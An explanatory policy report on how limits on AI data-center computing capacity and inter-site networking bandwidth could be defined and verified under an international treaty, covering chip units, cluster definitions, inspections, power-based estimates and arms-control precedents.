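# Verifying limits on data-center computing capacity and networking bandwidth under an international AI agreement

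## What would an agreement on data-center capacity and networking limit?

An agreement on data-center capacity and networking would be a treaty that caps how much computing power one AI facility may hold, how fast its chips may exchange data with chips elsewhere, or both. No such treaty is in force, but there are proposals. Most come from researchers who think governments may one day want to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems, and who have tried to work out which rules would let rival governments check each other's compliance.

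Most of these proposals regulate hardware, because outsiders can find and count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, sets out the case for this approach. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, and the equipment fills large sites, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Chips can't be copied like files, so a government can withhold them, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. Operations per second, memory and the connections between devices can also be measured, which a treaty needs in order to set numerical limits.

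### What an AI data center contains

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Engineers rate a chip by how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it can perform each second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures chips against Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, with each number occupying 16 bits of memory. Ten "H100-equivalents" are any mix of chips whose combined speed is ten times that of one H100.

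Chips sit in servers, also known as nodes. A common H100 server holds eight chips, so sixteen H100s make two nodes; in 2025 they cost about $500,000. Some newer designs are much bigger, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet in which 72 chips work as a single server. Interconnect is the general name for the links that carry data between chips, and its speed tends to drop with distance: fastest inside a server, slower between servers in one building, usually slower again between sites. A pod is a group of chips with fast links among themselves that a treaty would treat as one unit, so that a limit on data rates would apply to traffic between pods and leave traffic inside them alone. (Network engineers count in bits and model builders in bytes, at eight bits to the byte. A link of 800 megabits per second, or 800 Mb/s, moves 100 megabytes per second, or 100 MB/s.)

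The same chips can do two different jobs. One is training, which sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. At each step, every group of chips runs a batch of data through its own copy of the model, measures the error in the output, and computes a gradient, a list of corrections to the parameters that is about as large as the model itself. The groups then combine their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. In ordinary training, this exchange happens at every step for weeks or months, producing heavy, regular traffic.

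Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to produce outputs. One node or a few nodes hold the model, and the text of users' requests and the model's answers is tiny compared with a gradient. A limit on data rates might therefore obstruct training across many pods while leaving inference mostly unaffected. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites Scher and Thiergart (2024) for an early exploration of this idea, in which networking equipment outside the chips would enforce bandwidth limits that distinguish training from inference.

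The boundary is less clear in law than in this description. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. Their definition includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Generating those outputs takes a good deal of inference.

### What the number could apply to

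The most direct rule would be a training threshold, a cap on the total FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, open its code and data to review, and wait for inspectors to approve it. These limits are low compared with the computing used for existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10^24. A training threshold closely tracks what worries its supporters, the creation of a more capable model. But the total depends on how someone used a set of chips over months, and a building used for illegal training looks just like one used to answer customers' questions.

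A capacity cap limits the total FLOP/s of a facility. Inspectors can check it by counting chips, without learning what the chips have computed. However, the cap restricts inference and harmless research as much as the training of a dangerous model. The draft treaty softens this by requiring monitoring for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so large data centers could keep operating under supervision.

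A networking limit caps the rate at which data may pass between defined groups of chips. Without it, an operator could keep each group under its capacity cap but link many groups to work as one larger cluster.

One formula connects the capacity of a facility to the size of a training run:

training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains over the whole run. It stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The calculations here assume 40%, an ordinary figure for a large run. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation deliver 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 158 million seconds, or about five years. With 16,000 H100s, the same run takes 44 hours. Other combinations at 40% utilisation are as follows.

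| H100s on one run | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 months |
| 16,000 | 26 minutes | 44 hours | 9 days |

A capacity cap sets the shortest time in which one facility can finish a training run, but it does not forbid a run of any particular size. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they argue that an illegally large run would be infeasibly slow on hardware below their monitoring limit. That seems right for 10^24 FLOP, which would take sixteen chips two years even at 100% utilisation. The argument is less convincing for the smaller runs that their draft also regulates. Sixteen unmonitored chips could pass 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a developer must report a run, in under three weeks. They could pass 10^23 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for further training of an existing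 model, in about six months. For runs of that size, the draft would have to depend on the legal prohibition and on other ways of catching violators.

The formula also has a gap in its first term, which should count all the chips working on one training run, wherever they are. A thousand sites with sixteen H100s each contain 16,000 H100s. If their owner can make them train one model together at full efficiency, the training time falls from five years back to two days while every site stays within its cap. Whether the owner can do this depends largely on how much data the sites can exchange.

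### What it means to verify the limits

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include exceeding these limits among the violations that states would need to detect. They distinguish unauthorized AI development, such as a training run above an agreed FLOP threshold, from unauthorized data centers, such as one that exceeds a maximum computing capacity or a networking limit. The distinction is useful because a state can break the rule on data centers before it has trained anything.

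They use "verify" to mean being able to detect non-compliance by a party that is trying to hide it. They want detection to come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and to be reliable enough that a violation is very likely to be found. They cite a 1946 US State Department report on the control of atomic energy that contains the same two requirements.

As the table shows, how early inspectors need a warning depends on the size of the cluster. If a state already owns 16,000 linked H100s, inspectors who learn of an illegal run three days after it began are too late, and they would have needed to know beforehand that the cluster existed. They have years if the state's largest cluster holds only sixteen chips. People in arms control use the term "breakout time" for the time a party would need, after it stops complying, to complete what the treaty prohibits. A capacity cap is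 attractive in large part because it lengthens breakout time, whatever the owner of the chips intends.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses "verification" more broadly, to mean one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and lists deterrence and confidence-building as benefits alongside detection. On this view, a prover wants to show that it is complying, preferably without revealing its models or military secrets, and a verifier wants grounds to believe it. A good check also helps an honest state, because it can show its compliance to a rival that would otherwise assume it was cheating.

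Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, from satellite images and power-consumption data to inspections and reporting functions built into the chips. They call the work an initial step and don't claim it is systematic. In 2024, the capacity cap had at least an outline of an inspection procedure, but the networking limit was barely developed. Their list of things to check at a data center includes total FLOP/s but not data rates. The closest they come is suggesting that chips or network cards could report when too many chips are connected together.

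### Why some people want such limits and others object

The case for a treaty usually begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every area. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that building one too soon could cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt, which might last decades. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, reaches the same conclusion on national security grounds. A slower pace would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment or AI-assisted weapons, so people who don't accept the extinction argument may still want some limit.

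On this argument, the limit has to be international because restraint by one country achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI developer OpenAI has also proposed international oversight. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect any effort above a certain level of capability or computing resources, and suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make this workable.

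Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do than cap computing power, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. OpenAI's leaders have since moved toward a capability measure. In November 2026, they called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as the most promising basis, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A cap on chips applies before there is a model whose perplexity can be measured, and a foreign inspector can check it without access to anyone's model.

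Existing rules and promises fall well short of either cap. The White House accord of September 2026, which several large AI companies signed, is voluntary, and the controls that Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes are internal safeguards, an oversight team, outside auditors and a board committee. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 contains a FLOP figure, but The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it is a trigger for regulation, not a limit. Companies with large AI revenues or research budgets that train above 10^25 FLOP would face duties such as audits and disclosure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. A cap would apply whether or not anyone had shown a model to be dangerous.

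The loudest objection concerns national advantage. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in a passage quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto), treated an American call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China and preserve US dominance. Both were responding to a general proposal to slow AI development, not to a data-center cap, but a cap that froze the current distribution of chips would invite the same complaints.

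Other critics doubt that governments would do it well. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether deliberate pacing would do more good than harm, and they worry about clumsy regulation, including broad bans on new data centers. They still want governments to speed up work on verification technology, so that distrustful states can reach an agreement if one proves necessary. This seems sensible for anyone undecided about the treaty itself. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it, and they think checks on AI in data centers could be ready within a few years of serious effort.

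Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, could leak sensitive information to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also take seriously the opposite objection, that the treaty is too lenient, because a state that withdrew could use its existing chips at once, whereas a state without chips or chip factories might need a decade to build them.

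The hardest objection to answer may be that training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit on hardware allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that pace, a model that takes sixteen H100s five years to train today would take them less than seven months in two years' time. The draft treaty tries to stop this decline by banning research on better training methods, which its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea. The other remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency do this as algorithms improve. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the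 change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. However, a limit of sixteen H100s that fell threefold a year would be below two after two years. Scher and colleagues accept that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, with no obvious or morally acceptable way to monitor them.

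## How can a maximum computing capacity be defined?

A capacity cap needs a unit, so that an owner and an inspector adding up the capacity of the same chips get the same total, and a boundary that determines which chips to include. The unit is easier to define, although chip designers keep changing what performance figures mean.

### Counting chips

The simplest unit is the chip. Counting chips requires no formula, but a cap of 1,000 chips treats old and new models alike. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The H100 performs 989 trillion, and each chip in the GB300 NVL72, a newer 72-chip cabinet, performs about 2,500 trillion. An owner who replaced every A100 with a GB300 chip would have about eight times the capacity and stay within the cap.

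A chip count also requires a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, borrow the criteria of US export controls, which are a chip's total performance, its performance density (roughly, performance relative to its size) and whether its maker markets it for data centers. US officials have already had to update those criteria once. Scher and Thiergart also worry about gaming processors, which people might pool for AI training as they once pooled hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

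Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so in their 2025 draft treaty they add up the operations per second of any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI.

### Operations per second, and at what precision

A cap in FLOP/s limits computing speed, which matters most for training time. An inspector can calculate a data center's capacity by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet and adding the results. Training runs sustain less than peak speed, but peak speed doesn't depend on how skilled the owner's engineers are.

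A chip has several peak speeds, which makes it harder to define a single maximum. It works faster when each number takes up fewer bits, because the arithmetic is simpler and there is less data to move. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. A GB300 chip performs about 2,500 trillion at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 and 15,000 trillion at 4. Makers also often advertise speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications because the model contains zeros in a regular pattern. This assumption doubles most of these figures.

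Writing one precision into the treaty would settle disputes only temporarily, because developers have moved to lower precisions over time. They once trained at 32 bits and then moved to 16, and Scher and colleagues already assume 8 bits when they estimate how long a violation would take. If a treaty counted only 16-bit speed, designers could leave that speed alone and improve 4-bit arithmetic instead, and the cap would not count the improvement. Even without a treaty, Nvidia raised 4-bit speed by half between the GB200 and the GB300 and left 16-bit and 8-bit speed unchanged.

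The draft treaty handles numerical precision better for training runs than for facilities. It would count a training run's total FLOP as either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve the reported total by switching to 8-bit numbers. The treaty's unit for a facility's computing capacity has no such rule.

### Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

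Total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls, is an attempt to make precision matter less. The formula in the draft treaty is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers being multiplied

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, without sparsity. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. For the H100, multiplying 989 trillion operations per second by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,824, and multiplying 1,979 trillion by 8 bits gives almost the same result. TPP doesn't depend on the precision as long as halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

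Each GB300 chip has a TPP of about 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so although the chip is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, its TPP is only one and a half times as high. The export rules use the highest value, so they would reflect only part of Nvidia's improvement at 4 bits. If developers learn to train equally good models at 4 bits, TPP will understate what the newer chips can do.

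The United States has tried to ration computing by total processing performance (TPP). According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration adopted in its last days, gave large American cloud companies and certain allies access to far more TPP than it gave other countries. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, but by February 2026 it had not rescinded it.

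An H100-equivalent is a more readable way to state the same quantities, and it remains usable as a unit after people stop buying H100s. However, the draft treaty defines it in two ways, as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits or as a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for an H100, but a GB300 cabinet counts as 182 H100-equivalents under the first and 273 under the second.

### Electrical power

Electrical power is the crudest unit and the easiest to measure from outside a data center, since utilities already meter it. Governments already use power thresholds for other purposes. American export guidance, as described by Morgan Lewis, recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* applies to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts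 of new load for AI work.

Efficiency gains weaken a power limit with every generation of chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run around 8,000 H100s, leaving cooling aside. A GB300 cabinet draws something like 140 kilowatts, so the same 10 megawatts can run about 71 cabinets, which have the 16-bit speed of 13,000 H100s. Ansari (2026) also points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

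### A worked conversion

Suppose a facility holds 1,000 80-gigabyte A100s, 1,000 H100s and ten GB300 cabinets, for 2,720 chips in all. The table gives the capacity of one cabinet and of the whole facility in H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the row for fastest speed compares each chip's fastest floating-point mode with the H100's 8-bit speed.

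| Measure | One GB300 cabinet | The whole facility |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 72 | 2,720 |
| Electrical power | about 110 | about 2,700 |
| Speed at 16 bits | 182 | 3,140 |
| Highest TPP | 273 | 4,050 |
| Memory | 259 | 4,590 |
| Fastest floating-point speed | 546 | 6,620 |

Measuring speed at 8 bits instead of 16 would not change the cabinet's figure, because both chips run twice as fast at 8 bits. Measuring at 4 bits would triple the cabinet's figure but only double the facility's, because nearly three quarters of the facility's chips lack a 4-bit floating-point mode. Under a cap of 4,000 H100-equivalents, this owner would be well under the limit at 16 bits, slightly over it by TPP, and 65% over it by fastest speed. The choice of unit alone creates this gap, which is large for a treaty between rivals to leave open.

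### Earlier limits on supercomputers

In the 1990s, US export controls on powerful computers already used a measure of computing capacity called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula adjusted for the length of the numbers, so a 16-bit operation counted for half as much as a 64-bit one. Each additional processor in a large machine counted for less, and for less still if the processors had separate memories and slow links between them.

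The formula was carefully designed, but its limits did not last, because ordinary microprocessors kept reaching them and buyers could link widely available machines into a cluster. In January 2001, President Clinton announced that the limit for a group of countries including China and Russia would rise from 28,000 to 85,000. A year later, President Bush raised it to 190,000.

In 2006 the United States switched to adjusted peak performance. This measure multiplies each processor's speed in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers at once) or 0.3 for others, then adds up the results. It is simpler and suits scientific simulation, which often needs 64-bit numbers. AI training doesn't need them, and the GB300 chip scores much lower than the older H100 because it performs under 2 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with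 at least 34 trillion for the H100.

So officials had to revise both the number and the formula. When chips were improving quickly, they revised the number every year or two. A government can revise its own export rules fairly easily, but under a treaty, rivals would have to renegotiate their agreement for each revision, knowing exactly which of them would gain from it.

### The covered chip cluster

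The most developed definition is the covered chip cluster in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A set of chips falls under monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either computing capacity or memory. The computing threshold is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 253,184. (A single H100 coincidentally has a TPP of 15,824, which is 989 times 16 bits rather than 989 times 16 chips.) The memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes, at 80 gigabytes per H100.

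The drafters chose sixteen for several reasons. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, sixteen H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The times in the earlier table are longer because it assumed 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so hobbyists wouldn't break the rule by accident. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find, but the drafters think the limit may have to drop to eight.

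The argument about hobbyists will weaken as hardware gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times a year. Sixteen H100s cost $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the same computing capacity would cost about $135,000 five years later, which many more small companies and a few enthusiasts could afford.

Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed and say only briefly that they include it to prevent illicit training across several small clusters. They probably reason that if a model doesn't fit in the memory of one group of chips, the operator has to split it across groups, which must then pass intermediate results back and forth within every training step. This is much harder to do over slow links. A group that can hold the whole model can instead train alone for a while and then exchange updates with other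 groups. During training, a group must store the model's parameters, the gradient and some running averages, which with a common method take about 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes hold a model of about 80 billion parameters.

The speed and memory tests cover different hardware. The drafters list a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips as an example of a covered cluster. It has the speed of about 30 H100s but only 1,024 gigabytes of memory, so it is covered only because of its speed. Nvidia slowed down its H20 chip for sale in China but equipped it with 96 gigabytes of memory. An owner would need 107 H20s to exceed the limit on speed, but only 14 to exceed the limit on memory.

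A memory test also partly compensates for the weakness of a 16-bit measure. Under a limit based on 16-bit speed, an owner could keep six GB300 chips outside monitoring. If they could train entirely at 4 bits and 50% utilisation, these chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight and a half months rather than two years. Because each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, the memory test allows only four, which would need nearly thirteen months. The TPP test also allows only four if it uses the 4-bit figure. Actual training would take longer, since some steps still need higher precision. These estimates suggest that the drafters should drop the 16-bit alternative and keep the TPP and memory tests.

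An owner can partly get around the memory test, which counts only the memory attached to the AI chips. Engineers can move some of the data structures used in training into a server's ordinary memory, which slows training somewhat, or store them in fewer bits.

### Which chips count together

The total in any of these units depends on whether it covers a room, a campus or a country. The draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in aggregate, or if they work together over a network.

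The location test is the easiest to check. It applies even if the owner has unplugged every cable, which makes sense because someone could plug them back in overnight. The drafters list three servers with eight H100s each in one building as an example of a covered cluster. They don't define "co-located" any further, though, which leaves it unclear whether chips with different owners count together. If two unrelated companies rent space in the same building and each own ten H100s, a strict reading would treat the chips as one cluster of twenty. But if the definition required common ownership, a violator could evade it by registering each server to a different company.

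The drafters picked 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would stay below it. It is very low for a data center, where an H100 server typically has eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second each. The wording is less clear for large groups, because the limit applies to the sum of the bandwidth between all the servers. Thirty computers in thirty homes, each with a one-gigabit-per-second connection, together exceed 25 gigabits per second. Presumably they should count only if they are exchanging data with each other, but then the number would describe traffic rather than equipment.

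The condition that the chips work together over a network closes the remaining gaps on paper, but it is the only condition an inspector can't check by looking at hardware. For example, two distant sites with a slow link are separate clusters while they serve customers but become a single cluster when they train a model together. The draft also prohibits parties from breaking up a cluster to escape the definition, and owners of small sets of chips from rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. These rules give governments grounds to act on evasion they have discovered, but don't help them discover it.

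American regulators have tried a narrower boundary. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told companies to report large computing clusters to the government. The official text in the Federal Register (2023) defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The connections could be "transitive", so if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, all three count.

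The order didn't state a numerical precision, so the number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second varies. It takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and half as many at 8 bits, or 40,000 GB300s at 16 bits and under 7,000 at 4 bits. Even the lowest of these is more than a thousand times the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. That gap is reasonable given their different purposes, since the order asked only for information about the largest sites. In a treaty, the main defect of the order's definition would be that it applies to a single data center, so an operator could stay under the limit by splitting the chips between two neighbouring buildings.

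In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal dropped the single-data-center condition, so machines in different buildings could count together if the links between them were fast enough. It specified speeds without sparsity and counted a multiply-accumulate step as two operations, which removed two ways for companies to arrive at different totals, but it still did not specify the numerical precision. The bureau also raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The operator of a large cluster with 200-gigabit-per-second links would have had to report it under the order but not under the proposed rule, so an operator could have avoided reporting by choosing somewhat slower equipment. The bureau estimated that at most fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds for models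 and clusters.

The proposal doesn't seem to have gone further. The AGORA database of AI rules still listed it as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The order behind it was revoked on January 20, 2025. *House Document 119-28* (2025), a White House letter to Congress, states that Executive Order 14148 revoked it, while Ansari names Executive Order 14179. Ansari still regards the reporting scheme as proof that governments can administer rules of this kind, though it relied on self-reported company figures and nobody tested it against an operator who wanted to cheat.

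Such an operator would probably spread its chips across several sites instead of building one big cluster. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a state divides a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among twenty data centers with 5,000 each. They suppose that this might cost 30% more than using a single site, and note that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. With a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents per cluster, each site would be legal by every unit in the table. The twenty sites might still count as one illegal cluster, depending on the links between them and what the state was using them for.

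## How can a data center's computing capacity be checked, and undeclared capacity found?

Inspectors can check the capacity of a declared data center by counting its chips, if the government lets them in. Showing that the government has no chips elsewhere is much harder, and it gets harder as the cap gets lower, because satellites can see a site with 100,000 H100s but sixteen H100s fit in a single cabinet.

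### Inspecting a declared site

No government has carried out an inspection under an AI treaty, so the procedure has to come from proposals and arms control. In the core procedure that Scher and Thiergart outline, inspectors would visit each data center, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave.

The owner would first hand over an inventory with the location of every server and the model and serial number of every chip. Inspectors would add up the capacity in the treaty's unit and compare the list with sales and customs records. This comparison can expose a problem before anyone opens a server. For example, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports collected in *Diversion and resale*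 (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

Inspectors would then walk through the building, count the servers, and open a random sample to see whether the chips match the inventory. The size of the sample depends on what they are looking for. If a fraction f of the servers differ from the inventory and inspectors open n of them, the chance of finding at least one false server is roughly:

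chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Opening a sample of servers is a good way to detect extra capacity in a declared building, but a poor way to detect the removal of a few chips. For example, a site might declare 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. To secretly raise its capacity by a fifth using chips as fast as the GB300, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the owner would have to replace about 13% of the chips. Inspectors who opened just 22 servers would have a 95% chance of noticing. If the owner instead removed the sixteen chips from two servers to equip a hidden cluster, inspectors would have to open about 970 servers for the same chance.

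Electronic identifiers could make a complete check practical. Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, so inspectors could query all 10,000 chips without opening any equipment. The proof relies on a secret key stored in each chip, and anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another device answer in its place. The check therefore depends on the chips' physical security.

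New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, combined declarations, identifiers and samples in much the same way. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

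Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. At New START's rate of 18 visits a year, one team would need almost 28 years to visit each of them once.

Seals and cameras keep a chip count reliable for longer. After counting, inspectors could put seals on server cabinets and on rooms that hold spare chips. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a door, but it shows the next inspector that someone did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely uses both seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material and equipment. Seals would be harder to use in data centers, because chips fail and technicians have to replace them. The parties would need rules for breaking a seal, recording the replacement and keeping the failed chip for inspectors to collect.

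In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its Yongbyon nuclear complex and expelled the inspectors. Other countries knew about the breach immediately but could no longer see what was happening inside. If the same happened at a data center with 16,000 linked H100s, they would have little time to respond, because those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days. Permanently stationed inspectors could report a breach sooner at sites that large, but they could not physically stop a government from using its own chips.

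Visits also have to be made at short notice, since two men with a van can move sixteen H100s in an afternoon. The US Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, lists "periodic" audits as one way for exporters to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or the owner will remove the evidence first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but arms-control negotiators reached the same conclusion long ago.

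The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest version of this right. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have to give only 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. The host can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter, although the convention provides for checks on departing vehicles in the meantime. No government is known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. Accusing another state in public carries political risks, and challenges might be just as rare under an AI treaty that relied on them. Routine random visits wouldn't require an accusation, and inspectors could also use them to examine a site's network equipment.

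### Estimating capacity from electricity

A data center's power consumption gives a rough estimate of its computing capacity without a site visit. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its public database of large AI data centers, describes the calculation. Epoch AI starts with each chip's share of its server's power draw and multiplies it by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. It then multiplies the result by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment, to account for cooling and electrical losses. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

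At 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, each H100 accounts for 1.25 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.2, the total per chip is:

1.25 × 1.14 × 1.2 = 1.71 kilowatts

At that rate, 100 megawatts could supply about 58,000 H100s. With a PUE of 1.4, it could supply about 50,000. Scher and Thiergart give a lower figure of roughly 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts each, which would allow 83,000 on the same supply. Their figure probably leaves out most of the cooling, because it is very close to what the server alone draws.

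The answer also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, as Google installs newer chips. The table below converts these figures and those for Nvidia's hardware to a site that draws 100 megawatts in total with a PUE of 1.2.

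| Equipment | H100-equivalents on 100 megawatts |
|---|---|
| H100 servers | 58,000 |
| Google Omaha's chips, September 2026 | 70,000 |
| GB300 cabinets | 95,000 |
| Google Omaha's chips, projected for late 2028 | 191,000 |

An outsider who knew a data center's power draw but not its type of chip could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of three. This possible error will grow. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt increases about 1.6-fold each year, so computing that takes 100 megawatts today would need less than 10 megawatts in five years.

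Metered power use can also understate the computing capacity that a cap is meant to limit, because chips may be running below maximum power or switched off. If the servers averaged 60% of their maximum power, a site that drew 100 megawatts could hold about 97,000 H100s. The size of the site's grid connection is often a better guide, since it limits how many chips can run at once, although an owner may have built it with room to expand.

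Wasil and colleagues suggest going further and converting a site's energy use into an estimate of the FLOP it has performed. They accept that crude measurements may reveal only large violations. Even a fairly large training run can be hard to detect in a monthly electricity bill. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1.2 gigawatt-hours including cooling, which a 100-megawatt site uses in half a day.

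By contrast, sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, or 27 with cooling and other overheads, which is roughly as much as 25 American homes. Small factories and office buildings use more, so no grid operator would notice. An entire training project can also use little power by industrial standards. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large openly published language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Electricity data can help enforce a cap in the tens of thousands of H100s, but not a cap of sixteen.

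### Looking for undeclared buildings

Analysts already use satellite and drone images to help find and measure large AI data centers. Epoch AI finds most sites through news, company announcements and other databases, then buys satellite images to study them. It looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Drones with thermal cameras sometimes help show whether a building is operating.

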